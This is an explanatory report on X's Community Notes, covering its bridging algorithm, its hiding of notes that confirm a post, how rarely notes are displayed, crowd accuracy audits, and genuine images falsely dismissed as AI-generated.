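These shares exaggerate how rarely fact-checkers confirm genuine material, because the verdict depends on which claim they rate. PolitiFact's article on Netanyahu's hand in effect confirmed that a video was genuine, but it rated the rumour about the video, so the archive lists it as "Pants on Fire". An AI model that used the archive to estimate how often disputed claims are false would still start with too high an estimate.

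### The notes X never displays

The rules of Community Notes on X favor notes that call a post misleading over notes that confirm it. X's help page describes the system as a way to add context to "potentially misleading posts". Wack and Warren call notes that say a post is misleading "flagging" notes, and notes that say it isn't "verifying" notes. Contributors may write either kind, but only flagging notes can earn helpful status. Other raters can see a verifying note, but ordinary readers of the post can't, however highly the raters score it.

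Wack and Warren confirmed this in X's public scoring code. Two rules promote notes to display, and both skip any note that classifies the post as not misleading. The rules that reject notes apply to those notes too.

Until March 2022, X assigned statuses to verifying notes as it did to other notes. It stopped because, it said, raters often marked them with the tag "Tweet doesn't need a note". The ratings don't support that reason very well. For notes from 2021, raters used the tag in 4.2% of "not helpful" ratings on verifying notes and 17.4% of those on flagging notes. Later in 2022, X resumed assigning statuses to verifying notes, except "helpful", which its documentation says it plans to allow eventually. By October 2026, contributors had written about 615,000 verifying notes. Two of them had "helpful" status, both from the 2021 pilot, compared with 267,538 flagging notes.

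Contributors can still defend a genuine video by adding a note to a post that calls it fake, but people who have only seen the video won't see that note.

### How often doubted posts are accurate

The rule would do readers little harm if nearly everything they doubted were false. Wack and Warren tested this using public requests from X users asking Grok to check someone's post. They drew a 10% random sample of replies from January and February 2026 that tagged Grok and contained a phrase such as "is this true" or "fact-check this". They removed posts that were no longer online and posts that were themselves replies, which Community Notes rarely covers.

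| Selection step | Requests | Posts asked about |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 47,899 | 39,186 |
| Post still online | 42,107 | 34,691 |
| Post is not itself a reply | 36,675 | 29,294 |
| Grok's answer recovered | 30,390 | 24,439 |
| Answer is clearly true or false | 23,572 | 19,042 |

A small Claude model classified Grok's answers as true, false, mixed or declined. Two people classified 100 of the same answers, and when one of them and Claude both chose true or false, they agreed about 96% of the time. Each post's label was Grok's first clear verdict on it.

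Of the 19,042 posts with a clear verdict, Grok judged 51.4% to be true. If mixed and declined answers are included, it judged 40.0% of posts true and 37.9% false. Counting each request separately lowers the 51.4% to 46.9%, because posts judged false attracted more requests. By any of these measures, true verdicts are several times as common as in the professional archives.

The main limitation is that the study measures accuracy by Grok's own verdicts, which are sometimes wrong. As a check, Wack and Warren had a search-based model from Perplexity rate a sample of 600 requests without seeing Grok's answers. Excluding posts it couldn't resolve and a few it rated mixed, Perplexity agreed with 84.2% of Grok's true verdicts and 79.8% of its false ones. Treating Perplexity as correct barely changes the number of claims rated true, because the errors nearly cancel. Out of every 100 requests with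 a clear answer, Grok rated 46.9 true and 53.1 false. Perplexity would confirm 39.5 of the true verdicts and reverse 10.7 of the false ones, bringing the number rated true to 50.2.

Agreement between two models is weaker evidence than agreement with the facts, because both models search the same web and can repeat the same error. But Grok would have to be wrong very often to overturn the result. For the real share of accurate posts to be as low as 30%, about half of Grok's "true" verdicts would have to be mistaken, even if 90% of its "false" verdicts were right.

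The requests are less clear as evidence of doubt. Someone who asks "is this true?" may be disputing a post, hoping for support in an argument, or just curious, so the 51.4% share is not a false alarm rate. Insincere requests don't seem to explain the result, since excluding those that Claude coded as rhetorical or off-topic raises the share only to 53.2%. A bigger limitation is that only 5% of the answered requests concerned whether an image or video was authentic, perhaps because the search phrases didn't include "is this real" or "is this AI".

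Of the 29,294 posts that users had asked about, 84.4% had no Community Note of any kind and only 3.3% displayed one. Posts that Grok judged false displayed a note more often than those it judged true (7.0% against 1.6%), but the absence of a displayed note was only weak evidence that a post was accurate. Going by Grok's verdicts, it should have raised a reader's estimate of that probability from 51.4% to about 53%.

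Contributors wrote 2,981 verifying notes on 1,557 of these posts, more than a quarter of all the notes there, but X could display none of them. Raters marked verifying notes helpful 60.6% of the time, compared with 50.0% for flagging notes. Anyone who wanted to add a visible note to an accurate post had to flag it. In one displayed note, on a post that Grok had judged true, the contributor first acknowledged that "the core story is true" and then corrected two details.

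Lifting the ban would not solve the problem by itself. Where Grok gave a clear verdict, 1,046 of the verifying notes were on posts it judged true and 1,037 were on posts it judged false. People may write such notes mainly to defend posts that others have attacked, whether or not the posts deserve it. Raters marked notes on the posts judged false as helpful slightly more often, 62.2% of the time against 58.6%. These are raw approval rates, and the scores X's algorithm would calculate might separate the two groups better. Wack and Warren suggest that X consider displaying verifying notes that meet the same standards of evidence and agreement as flagging notes.

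### The case for checking suspicious claims

A fact-checker with limited time has good reason to start with claims that look false. Lee and colleagues call this preference understandable, and an article confirming what everybody already believes would waste effort. Fakes are also plentiful. According to Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026), AI-generated false content alone now makes up nearly a quarter of what the British fact-checking charity examines.

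The argument works well for true claims that nobody doubts. It is weaker for true claims that many people reject, because those people hold a false belief that an article could correct. If the harm is equal, a true claim that many people reject deserves as much checking time as a false claim that equally many believe. The requests to Grok suggest that doubted truths are common, including in popular posts. Among the fifth of posts with the most likes, Grok judged 49.1% to be true.

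We can't tell from the requests how much harm the doubts did, or whether a professional could have found the evidence to settle them, and many may have been about trivia. So it could be reasonable for a fact-checker to publish more verdicts of "false" than of "true". But a median share of 1.1% for "true" verdicts is hard to justify unless true claims that people doubt are much less harmful or much harder to check.

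Confirmations may also find an audience once people are in doubt. Wack and Warren cite a survey experiment in four countries in which people were more willing to engage with a correction framed as confirming something true than with one framed as refuting something false. "It's real" is unsurprising to readers who never questioned the picture, but it is the more surprising verdict for someone who thinks the picture is probably fake.

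### Genuine pictures called AI-generated

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which tracks extremism and online manipulation, assessed 1,200 posts about the war in Gaza that mentioned AI. The posts came mostly from X, YouTube and Reddit, in late 2023 and late summer 2024. ISD's *How The Specter of AI Has Distracted from The Reality* (2024) reports that in the October 2023 sample, 62% of the posts mentioning a specific authentic image or video falsely called it AI-generated.

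The 62% figure shows that when the subject of AI came up around a genuine picture, the result was usually a false alarm. That isn't the share of viewers who disbelieved genuine footage, because people who accepted a video had little reason to bring up AI, so posts that mention it heavily overrepresent accusers.

About a quarter of all the posts claimed that all or most of the material from some group was AI-generated, often based on one example. Users on both sides did this, dismissing footage of casualties in Gaza and evidence of the Hamas attack of October 7. They pointed to the colour of blood or to distortions that appeared when they magnified an image. They also shared screenshots from free AI detectors, and some of the wrong results appeared in Community Notes.

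AI-image detectors can make a guess look like a measurement. In spring 2026, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, ran 15 authentic photographs related to the Iran war through five leading detectors. The detectors labeled the photographs AI-generated in 10 of 75 tests (13.33%), and the worst one did so 40% of the time. Someone who wants to discredit a genuine photograph can try several tools and publish only the result that suits them.

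ISD later reviewed 300 posts about the 2024 US election from X, YouTube and Reddit. Its researchers argue in *Disconnected from reality* (Jacobs, Meyer and Frances-Wright, 2024) that reports playing down AI's role in that election may have been mistaken, partly because talk about AI had its own effects. These would not show up in a count of the fakes in circulation.

When strikes on Iran caused explosions in Tehran on June 13, 2025, fact-checkers at Factnameh, which covers Iran, expected the usual old pictures with new captions. They found none at first, as they recall in *The first AI war*, published by the European Digital Media Observatory. Residents were posting plenty of genuine images, and the misinformation consisted of claims that these were fake. Some users said a photograph of a corpse in the rubble came from Syria, but it was real and from Tehran.

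After a strike on an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab on February 28, 2026, Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small graves. Iranian authorities had reported about 170 deaths, most of them schoolchildren. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) describes how some opposition accounts in the Iranian diaspora immediately called the photograph AI-generated. Later checks confirmed it was authentic.

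Alimardani and Rigot also tell the story of Saeed Ismail, a young man displaced from northern Gaza who was raising money online to feed his family. Accounts on the social network Bluesky accused him of being an AI creation because the English text embroidered on his blanket was garbled, and he spent hours arguing that he was real. Image generators often garble text, but so do makers of cheap textiles who use English as decoration. As with Netanyahu's sixth finger, the accusers had found a real oddity and ignored the ordinary explanations for it.

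### The liar's dividend

Ismail's accusers had little to gain beyond attention. Someone incriminated by a genuine recording can gain far more by plausibly claiming that it is fake. The liar's dividend is the advantage people gain by dismissing real evidence as fabricated when everyone knows that convincing fabrications exist. The Star's *Fake news?* (2025) describes blaming AI as an increasingly popular strategy among politicians avoiding responsibility for something embarrassing, and reports that President Donald Trump has endorsed it. The article notes that AI is convenient to blame because it can't leak or sue.

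The liar's dividend grows with the number of fakes people think are in circulation. Suppose a politician denies every damaging recording, genuine or not. The denial carries no information, so a viewer who understands this must rely on an estimate of what share of such recordings are fake. If that estimate is 1%, the viewer stays 99% sure that the recording is real. If repeated exposés have raised the estimate to 25%, the viewer is only 75% sure, and a loyal supporter has a plausible excuse for ignoring the evidence. False exposés also raise the estimate, so people who post them for views can unintentionally help liars.

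Experiments support part of this mechanism. Wack and Warren cite a study in which fact-checks, media literacy advice and news coverage of misinformation all reduced belief in false information, but also made accurate information seem less credible. In another experiment they cite, warning labels on some false headlines made unlabelled headlines seem more accurate, which would shrink the liar's dividend for any recording without a label. The effect may depend on whether people are given a general reason to be suspicious or a label on a particular item. Neither result shows how much support a politician keeps by denying a genuine recording.

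Iran's recent history suggests that those who have long benefited from calling real evidence fake can also have their own genuine evidence dismissed. The Iranian state has for years dismissed evidence of its own violence as foreign fabrication, and its opponents dismissed the photograph of the graves as fake when Iranian officials released it, though it was genuine. Alimardani and Rigot add that during the strikes of June 2025, many Iranians assumed that the government was exaggerating or inventing the death toll until they saw the damage themselves. Decades of official lies account for much of that disbelief, so AI can't explain all of it.

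A confirmation from a source that both sides trust could remove the dividend by moving the viewer in the example from 75% back towards certainty. On X, such a confirmation wouldn't appear beneath the recording even if contributors who usually disagree all rated it helpful.

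## How Community Notes chooses which corrections to show

X shows a Community Note beneath a post only if people who usually disagree with each other find the note helpful. This way of scoring notes is called bridging. It means that a writer can't get a note shown by pleasing only their own followers, even though a post can spread widely with the support of one political side.

### From proposal to display

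New contributors can only rate notes that others have written. They can write their own once their ratings have helped decide the status of five notes, according to *Community Notes* (2025), a study of participation in different languages. A contributor's standing rises when their rating matches a note's eventual status and falls when it doesn't. The system therefore rewards raters for agreeing with the final status, whether or not it is correct.

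Every note starts with the status "Needs More Ratings" and is visible only to contributors. They rate it Helpful, Somewhat Helpful or Not Helpful, and an algorithm rescores the notes about once an hour. A high enough score changes the status to "Currently Rated Helpful", and a low enough one to "Currently Rated Not Helpful". X shows a note to everyone only if it is Currently Rated Helpful and disputes the post rather than defends it. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on Community Notes at X's parent company, explain in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that, in practice, a note needs about ten ratings to become Helpful and five to become Not Helpful.

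After a note qualifies as Helpful, it first spends roughly 30 to 60 minutes in a preview state. Its status can change until X locks it, normally two weeks after the note was written.

X publishes both the code and the ratings, so outsiders can check the results. *Request a Note* (2025) reports that a rerun of the algorithm matched 99.7% of the statuses X had assigned. (That is less impressive than it sounds, because a program that always answered "Needs More Ratings" would match nearly 90%.)

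### The rating model

The algorithm codes Helpful as 1, Somewhat Helpful as 0.5 and Not Helpful as 0. It then tries to predict each rating from four components:

predicted rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's score + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The overall average reflects how readily contributors as a whole call notes helpful, and leniency is how much more or less generous one rater is than that average. The two viewpoints are positive or negative numbers, and their product raises the predicted rating when the signs match and lowers it when they differ. The note's score is the approval that remains after the model accounts for everything else, and X compares that score with its threshold for display.

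X doesn't ask contributors about their politics. The algorithm starts without knowing any of these numbers and adjusts them all until its predictions fit the ratings as well as possible. Contributors who keep rating the same notes in opposite ways get viewpoint numbers of opposite sign. Li and Bakker (2026) note in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* that these numbers correlate closely with political ideology, negative for left-leaning rating patterns and positive for right-leaning ones.

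The model represents each viewpoint as a single number, so it captures only one main line of disagreement. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues designed the system at Twitter, where it was originally called Birdwatch. In their paper *Birdwatch* (2022), adding a second number reduced the typical prediction error only from 0.076 to 0.073. But their data came from a small American pilot, and a worldwide system may contain divisions that a left–right axis misses.

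The threshold for Helpful has been a score of 0.40 since the 2022 design. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) describes the current rule, which also requires the note's viewpoint to lie between −0.5 and 0.5 and sets further checks, such as a minimum margin of helpful over unhelpful ratings. The cut-off for Not Helpful was originally −0.08, while *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) gives it as −0.05. Most notes stay in the wide range between the Helpful and Not Helpful thresholds.

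### Two notes with 80% approval

Suppose 80 left-leaning raters, all with a viewpoint of −1, and 20 right-leaning raters, all at +1, rate two notes. Everyone on the left and nobody on the right approves of the first note, while 80% of each side approves of the second. Both notes get 80 approvals out of 100, so a simple vote would rank them equally.

To keep the arithmetic short, this example leaves out the overall average, leniency and the penalties described below. The model's prediction is then the note's score minus its viewpoint for the left, and the score plus the viewpoint for the right. For the first note, these predictions have to equal 1 and 0, which gives a score of 0.5 and a viewpoint of −0.5. For the second, both have to equal 0.8, so the score is 0.8 and the viewpoint is 0.

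| | Left approves | Right approves | All raters | Note's score | Note's viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First note | 100% | 0% | 80% | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Second note | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0.8 | 0 |

In this simplified case, the score is the average of the two sides' approval rates, so the left's four-to-one majority among the raters doesn't affect it.

The real model subtracts the overall average and the raters' leniency from each score before comparing it with 0.40. If those two added up to 0.3, the scores would drop to 0.2 and 0.5, and only the second note would pass. The first would also fail the viewpoint test, since −0.5 is just outside the permitted range.

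Before X adopted bridging, the pilot displayed notes that at least 84% of raters found helpful. Among the same 100 raters, a note could have reached 84% if all 80 people on the left and only four of the 20 on the right found it helpful. Under that rule, the side with more contributors could have decided almost alone which notes appeared.

### Why notes with few ratings score low

A note with three helpful ratings could be excellent, or three friends of its author could have been the first to rate it. To avoid reading too much into small samples, the algorithm adds a penalty for every number it estimates that differs from zero. The penalty on a given score is the same however many people have rated the note, but each helpful rating adds evidence for a higher score. The penalty therefore holds down the score of a note with few ratings but hardly affects one with hundreds, an effect statisticians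 call shrinkage.

Laprevotte calculates that the penalty currently has the same effect as adding about nine imaginary ratings of zero. If *k* people have rated a note, and the approval left over after the other components averages *r*, the note's score is *r* × *k*/(*k* + 8.97). With an average of 0.6, well above the threshold, the score rises with the number of ratings as follows.

| Number of ratings | Note's score | Reaches 0.40? |
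|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.21 | No |
| 10 | 0.32 | No |
| 20 | 0.41 | Yes |
| 50 | 0.51 | Yes |
| 100 | 0.55 | Yes |

This note would need 18 ratings to pass. With only ten, the average would have to be about 0.76.

The penalty on the score is also five times as heavy as the one on the viewpoint (0.15 against 0.03, each multiplied by the square of the value it penalizes). Suppose every rater sits at −1 and approves of a note. The model could credit the approval entirely to the note's quality, for a penalty of 0.15, or entirely to its political slant, for a penalty of 0.03. The split with the smallest penalty, 0.025, credits one-sixth to quality and five-sixths to slant. The score therefore can't rise above about 0.17, even if a thousand more people at −1 approve. Laprevotte points out that another approval from a like-minded rater can even lower a note's score.

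### How many notes readers see

About one in ten Community Notes ever appears on X. Published figures differ partly because they cover different periods and count different things.

Poynter (2025) reports on a study by the Spanish fact-checking site Maldita, which examined all 1,175,837 notes available from 2024 and found that 8.3% became visible. *Beyond the Crowd* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) examined 30,791 English-language notes on health and found that 2,971 (9.6%) were rated Helpful, 742 (2.4%) were rated Not Helpful, and 87.9% never received a verdict. X displays only notes rated Helpful, so the 9.6% is comparable to Maldita's 8.3%. The small difference could come from the topic, the language or the period, since the health notes go back four years.

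| Notes counted | Period | Share displayed |
|---|---|---|
| 437,396 notes | November 2022 to July 2024 | 10.0% at some point |
| 1,175,837 notes (Maldita) | 2024 | 8.3% |
| 30,791 English health notes | up to August 2025 | 9.6% |
| 857,256 notes | November 2025 to August 2026 | 10.7% |

The first row comes from *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026), which shows that display is often temporary. Of the notes that appeared, 30.2% later lost their Helpful status, so 7.0% of all the notes kept it. The last row is Laprevotte's count.

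A shortage of raters explains part of the low coverage. Miller and colleagues found that 54% of undecided notes had fewer than ten ratings, the practical minimum for display. The shortage is growing. According to *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026), contributors and automated writers submitted 1.59 times as many notes in the first half of 2026 as in the previous six months, while ratings per note fell by 35%. Together, these figures suggest that total ratings grew by only about 3%.

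Many notes stay undecided despite having enough ratings. Among human-written notes with at least ten ratings or a verdict, 10.4% were Helpful and 9.0% Not Helpful, which leaves about four in five without a verdict. Laprevotte examined 529,847 undecided notes that failed only on their score. About a third would have passed with more ratings like the ones they had. The other two-thirds would have needed better ratings from a broader range of people.

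Laprevotte could follow the full history of the older notes in the first group, and 68.8% of them received no further ratings from established contributors after the third day. For these notes, "Needs More Ratings" is effectively a final rejection, although nobody decided that they were bad.

### How long display takes

*Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) reports a median of 15.3 hours from a post to its first helpful note. The mean is much higher, at 65.7 hours, because a minority of posts wait for days or weeks. Notes that succeed take a median of 6.2 hours after they are written to become Helpful, so much of the delay comes before there is anything to rate. Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern for health posts, with a median of 10.4 hours until the first note and another 7.2 until its first verdict, favourable or not.

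Notes can be slower when events move quickly. In *The Trust-Consensus Paradox*, a study for ISD, de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld (2025) sampled popular false claims about Hurricanes Helene and Milton. Only 10% received a visible note, which appeared after 46 hours on average. By then, a note has almost no effect on reposts, according to estimates by Slaughter and colleagues.

These figures predate November 2025, when X added a second scoring model that can display notes with fewer ratings after the main model has evaluated them, so the wait may now be shorter. The medians also exclude posts that never get a helpful note, which are the great majority.

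### Why some notes disappear

Once a note is displayed, more people who dislike it see it. Chuai and colleagues found that the number of ratings rises sharply after a note appears, and that the ratings become more polarized. Contributors whose past ratings resemble the note author's add support, while those with opposing records add more negative ratings. Notes on health and politics were more likely than others to lose their status.

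Some of the opposition is organised. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes, Tow Center Speaks to Contributors* describes a note on a post claiming that Jacqueline Kennedy had sought methamphetamine under the guise of vitamin B shots. The note became Helpful within about three hours. The Telegram channel Shadow of Ezra then urged its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate the note unhelpful, and about a day later the note returned to "Needs More Ratings". The timing doesn't prove that the subscribers caused the change, but Tow Center researchers found at least twenty similar appeals by this channel and another.

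### What a Helpful rating means

A note's score measures how far people with different viewpoints agree that it is helpful. The calculation doesn't include any check of the facts, so a score of 0.40 doesn't mean the note has a 40% chance of being right, and it would make no sense to put such scores into the Brier formula. To find out how often notes at a given score are correct, someone has to check them against outside evidence, as several accuracy audits have done for displayed notes.

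Agreement among raters is an imperfect measure of a note's accuracy. If left and right share a misconception, a note that repeats it can score as highly as a sound one. Wojcik and colleagues also warn that raters may reject a well-sourced note because it is hard to read or sounds combative. A rater may also think that an accurate note adds nothing useful.

Displayed notes carry the suitably modest label "Readers added context they thought people might want to know", and X states that notes don't represent its own viewpoint. But the note itself may be worded as fact, and readers can't tell whether it barely passed or nearly everybody approved it. The undecided status is even less informative, because it covers notes that hardly anyone has rated, notes that everyone found mediocre and notes that one side loved and the other hated.

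### The case for requiring agreement

Wojcik and colleagues set a strict standard because they preferred missing good notes to displaying bad ones, which would damage the reputation of the system and the community behind it. They also thought that a note approved only by people who already agreed with it might have won their approval by confirming their beliefs.

Their surveys of Twitter users offer some support. In December 2021, people who saw notes chosen by a bridging algorithm were 41% less likely to agree with the misleading post than people who saw no note. For notes chosen by the 84% rule, the reduction was 22%, the same as for all tested notes combined, so choosing notes by vote had no measurable benefit. Republicans in particular found the bridging algorithm's choices more helpful, by about ten percentage points.

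The 41% reduction is probably an overestimate, because the designers used that survey to choose among eight algorithms, and the best result in such a comparison is usually partly due to chance. A second survey, in April 2022, found a reduction of about 26%. That figure may understate the effect of displayed notes, since the survey included some notes that scored too low to be displayed. Both surveys measured whether notes persuaded people, which is good only if the notes were right.

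### True corrections that divide people

The main objection is that accurate notes stay hidden when one side dislikes them. If 95% of the left and 20% of the right find a correct note helpful, the average in the simplified model is 0.575, and subtracting 0.3 as before leaves 0.275, well below the required 0.40. The note stays hidden however good its evidence is, and corrections of political falsehoods are the most likely to divide raters this way.

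De la Fuente and colleagues report that accurate, well-sourced notes on politically charged events often went unpublished, while roughly half of the displayed notes were on "soft news" such as culture and lifestyle. The second figure is weak evidence on its own, because soft news may make up a similar share of the notes contributors propose. Chuai and colleagues' finding that political notes lose their status more often is stronger evidence, because the notes compared had all passed the test once.

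Maldita recommends that platforms lower the required level of agreement. That would show more true corrections, but also more one-sided notes, and the algorithm can't distinguish between them. De la Fuente and colleagues also suggest that people across the political spectrum, who seem to trust Community Notes, might trust it less if it intervened more often in partisan disputes.

Laprevotte proposes a different change, which would display a note once its ratings were at least as strong on both sides as those behind five notes that X had already displayed. Tested on past ratings, the rule added 35,945 notes to the 91,670 that X had shown. Contributors whom X had picked at random to rate notes rated the added notes helpful 85.8% of the time, compared with 90.8% for the notes X had shown. When Laprevotte lowered the 0.40 threshold to get the same number of notes, the raters liked the additions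 somewhat less. His rule would mostly help notes that have too few ratings. It still requires support from both sides, so it would do little for a true correction that one side rejects.

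## How accurate crowd fact-checks are

Experiments with lay raters and audits of approved notes give some idea of how far agreement among raters can be trusted.

### Small crowds compared with professionals

In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) had 1,128 Americans and three professional fact-checkers rate the accuracy of 207 articles. Facebook supplied the articles, favouring ones that were spreading widely or that its software had flagged as possibly misleading. The professionals researched each article for up to half an hour. The lay participants read only the headline and opening sentence and spent about 36 seconds on each rating. Half of them also saw which site had published the article.

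The professionals often disagreed. All three chose the same label (true, misleading, false or can't tell) for 49.3% of the articles, and each chose a different one for 8.7%. Their accuracy ratings had an average correlation of 0.62, or 0.56 for political articles alone. Allen and colleagues used the 0.62 correlation as a benchmark for groups of lay raters balanced between Democrats and Republicans.

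| Ratings compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| One professional with another | 0.62 |
| Average of 8 lay raters who saw the publisher, with the three professionals' average | 0.58 |
| Average of 12 lay raters who didn't, with the three professionals' average | 0.57 |
| Average of 22 lay raters who saw the publisher, with the three professionals' average | 0.66 |
| Average of 4 journalists, with the three professionals' average | 0.81 |

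The results for 8 and 12 lay raters do not differ significantly from the benchmark, and the result for 22 is significantly higher. But the benchmark is too low for this comparison, because an average of three professionals' ratings contains less individual error than one professional's rating, so a rater's scores correlate more strongly with it. If professionals are about equally reliable, a fourth should have a correlation of about 0.72 with the average of the other three (0.62 divided by the square root of (1 + 2 × 0.62)/3). By that standard, 22 lay raters do slightly worse than one professional and clearly worse than a panel of four journalists, though their result is still impressive given that they spent half a minute on a headline.

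The crowd could also separate true articles from the rest. Given one article that most professionals had called true and one that they hadn't, 26 lay raters who saw the publishers gave the true one the higher average rating 86% of the time. Individual participants were much less reliable. The crowd was also less accurate when the professionals disagreed, classifying 74.2% of articles correctly, compared with 82.6% when the professionals were unanimous.

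*Moderating with the Mob* (Godel, Sanderson and colleagues, 2021) tested crowds on fresh news and reached a less favourable conclusion. Ordinary users, and machine-learning models built on their ratings, were less effective than professionals at identifying false news in real time, according to *Can Ordinary Users Effectively Fact Check Fake News in Real Time?*, a summary from CSMaP, the researchers' centre at New York University.

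Timing may explain much of the difference. Allen's lay participants rated the articles in February 2020, after the professionals had finished, when some of the facts may already have been widely known. Allen and colleagues warn that crowds might do worse when facts are changing quickly. A disputed war video is closer to Godel's conditions, since people have to judge it within hours.

Martel, Allen and colleagues (2023) review the research in *Crowds Can Effectively Identify Misinformation at Scale* and agree with the optimists. Three of the four also worked on the 2021 experiment, so their review is not an independent check on it. Some evidence from outside the laboratory is also favourable. In *Readable and neutral?*, Yao, Tian and Zhong (2024) cite a study that found Cofacts, a volunteer fact-checking community in Taiwan, to be about as accurate as two professional sites and faster.

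### Which errors averaging removes

Suppose 25 people estimate the probability that a video is fake, and each is typically off by 30 percentage points. If their errors are independent, overestimates and underestimates largely cancel, and the average is typically off by only 6 points (30 divided by the square root of 25). But if everyone also leans 20 points towards "fake", perhaps because the same shadow looks like a sixth finger to all of them, averaging does not reduce that shared error, however many people take part.

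In practice, most errors are partly shared among raters. If any two raters' errors have a correlation of *ρ*, the average of *k* raters is as accurate as the average of *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*) independent raters. With a correlation of 0.2, 25 raters are as accurate as 4.3 independent ones, and no crowd, however large, is more accurate than five. A hundred people agreeing that a video is fake may therefore justify much less confidence than a hundred independent judgments would.

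Like bridging, political balance helps only with errors that run in opposite directions on the left and right. Other errors may be common to both sides. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (Borenstein, Warren and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which crowd workers were generally overconfident about their ability to recognise true statements, and rated a statement as more truthful the more they liked the person who made it.

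Independent errors matter little in a large group, so there is hardly any need to exclude weak raters. When Allen and colleagues kept only the more politically knowledgeable half of their participants, groups of 26 did not agree significantly better with the professionals. Selecting raters did roughly halve the number needed.

### Two audits of health notes

Contributors to Community Notes choose which posts to correct and which notes to rate, so results from paid raters with assigned articles may not carry over. CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say* describes a study in the medical journal *JAMA* that checked a random sample of 205 of the 657 notes about COVID-19 vaccines written in the year from December 2022. Reviewers, including an infectious-disease doctor and a virologist, judged 97% of the sampled notes accurate, 2% partially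 accurate and 0.5% (one note) inaccurate. They agreed on 96% of the accuracy ratings before resolving their disagreements.

With 205 notes, sampling error alone means the true share of accurate notes could be anywhere from about 94% to 99%. A larger concern is that the cases were easy. In UC San Diego's *Study Finds X's (Formerly Twitter's) Community Notes Provide Accurate, Credible Answers*, one of the researchers says the notes typically dealt with "obvious misinformation". If nearly all the posts were plainly false, nearly any note saying so would be right, and the result would be weak evidence of how accurate notes are on difficult claims.

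Wu and colleagues applied a different test to 634 health notes with helpful status. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 judged whether the sources cited in each note were relevant to the post and, if so, whether the note represented them faithfully. It rejected 68 notes (10.7%) for relevance and another 89 (14.0%) for correctness, about a quarter in all. (The paper's text gives 11.7% for relevance, but the results it tabulates imply 10.7%.)

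| | Vaccine notes in *JAMA* | Health notes |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 205 notes, December 2022 to December 2023 | 634 notes with helpful status and working links, May 2022 to August 2025 |
| Judges | Reviewers including a doctor and a virologist | GPT-4.1 |
| Test | Whether the note is accurate | Whether its sources are relevant and the note represents them faithfully |
| Share that passed | 97% | 75% |

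A true note can fail the second test. In one of Wu's examples, a post claimed that the American Heart Association had warned of irreversible heart conditions in 90% of vaccinated people. The post was misleading, but the approved note cited a page from the association about heart disease in general, which did not mention vaccines and so did not refute the post.

The two results are therefore compatible. UC San Diego reports that 97.5% of the vaccine notes were entirely accurate. If the same were true of the health notes, only about 16 of the 634 would contain any inaccuracy, and at least 141 of the 157 that GPT-4.1 rejected would be accurate but badly sourced. The *JAMA* reviewers found that 93% of notes cited sources of high or moderate credibility, but a credible source doesn't necessarily support the note that cites it.

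GPT-4.1 may also have been too strict. It appears to have read only one passage of a few hundred words from each link, which software picked for its similarity to the post, so it could have missed support elsewhere on the page. Three graduate students reviewed 200 of its judgments and accepted all but one. But they saw the same passages, along with GPT-4.1's reasoning, so they would also have missed any support elsewhere on the page.

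Even so, two experts who examined the 89 notes rejected for correctness found claims that the sources did not support, distortions of the sources, and conclusions broader than the evidence. A note that goes beyond its evidence is overconfident even if its conclusion turns out to be true. Wu and colleagues suggest that raters reward fluent writing over factual rigour. Raters may also have skipped the links, or known from elsewhere that a note was right.

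Crowd approval was still informative, since 75% of the notes rated Helpful passed both of GPT-4.1's tests, compared with only 44% of those rated Not Helpful. But neither audit shows how often notes are right about whether a photograph or video is genuine. Fact-checkers can usually check vaccine claims against published research, but they may have no reliable source for a new video.

### How much notes borrow from professionals

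If contributors copy their conclusions from professional fact-checkers, agreement between the two doesn't independently confirm those conclusions. Borenstein and colleagues looked for links to fact-checks in 664,000 English notes written between January 2021 and January 2025. They found one in at least 5% of all notes, 7% of those with helpful status and 1% of those rated Not Helpful. An earlier study put the overall figure at 1.2%, possibly because it used a shorter list of fact-checkers and counted newspapers' fact-checking departments as ordinary news.

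In *References to unbiased sources increase the helpfulness of community fact-checks*, Solovev and Pröllochs (2025) analyzed the links in 41,128 notes from late 2022 and early 2023. Of these links, 3.34% led to fact-checkers, 50% to media outlets and 18% to public authorities. The odds that a rater would find a note helpful were 2.7 times as high if it linked to an outside source, and lower if the source was strongly partisan. Careful contributors probably both add links and write better notes, so the link itself may account for only part of the difference.

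Borenstein and colleagues conclude that high-quality notes cannot be produced independently of professional fact-checking. Their figures don't support a conclusion that strong, because 93% of helpful notes contain no link to a fact-check. But a contributor can learn from a fact-check that a quotation is invented and then cite only the original speech, so counting links gives a minimum for how much notes depend on professional fact-checkers.

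How much notes depend on fact-checkers varies by subject. Notes on posts tied to conspiracy theories or other broad narratives were about twice as likely to cite them. Borenstein and colleagues suggest that contributors need fact-checkers less for misleading pictures, because they can often debunk a picture with an example. For an old photograph with a new caption, a link to the original is enough. A video that may be AI-generated often has no original to link to, so contributors may have to rely on experts or AI detectors, and some notes have already included wrong results from these detectors.

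### Persuasive language in notes

In *Truth with a Twist*, Razuvayevskaya and Bontcheva (2026) ran a classifier that detects 23 persuasion techniques, including loaded language and exaggeration, on about two million notes. They compared the results with two professional collections, one of 681,346 fact-checks from organisations worldwide and one of 8,522 articles about pro-Kremlin disinformation. The notes did not contain more techniques on average than either collection, even though professional fact-checks go through editors and anyone who qualifies as a contributor can write a note.

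Length could explain at least part of this result. X limits notes to 280 characters, while the classifier processed up to 512 tokens of each text, which is several times as much. Longer texts have more room for rhetoric, and the comparison counted techniques per text rather than per sentence. The comparison shows that a typical note contains no more persuasion techniques than a professional article, but it doesn't show that contributors write more neutrally.

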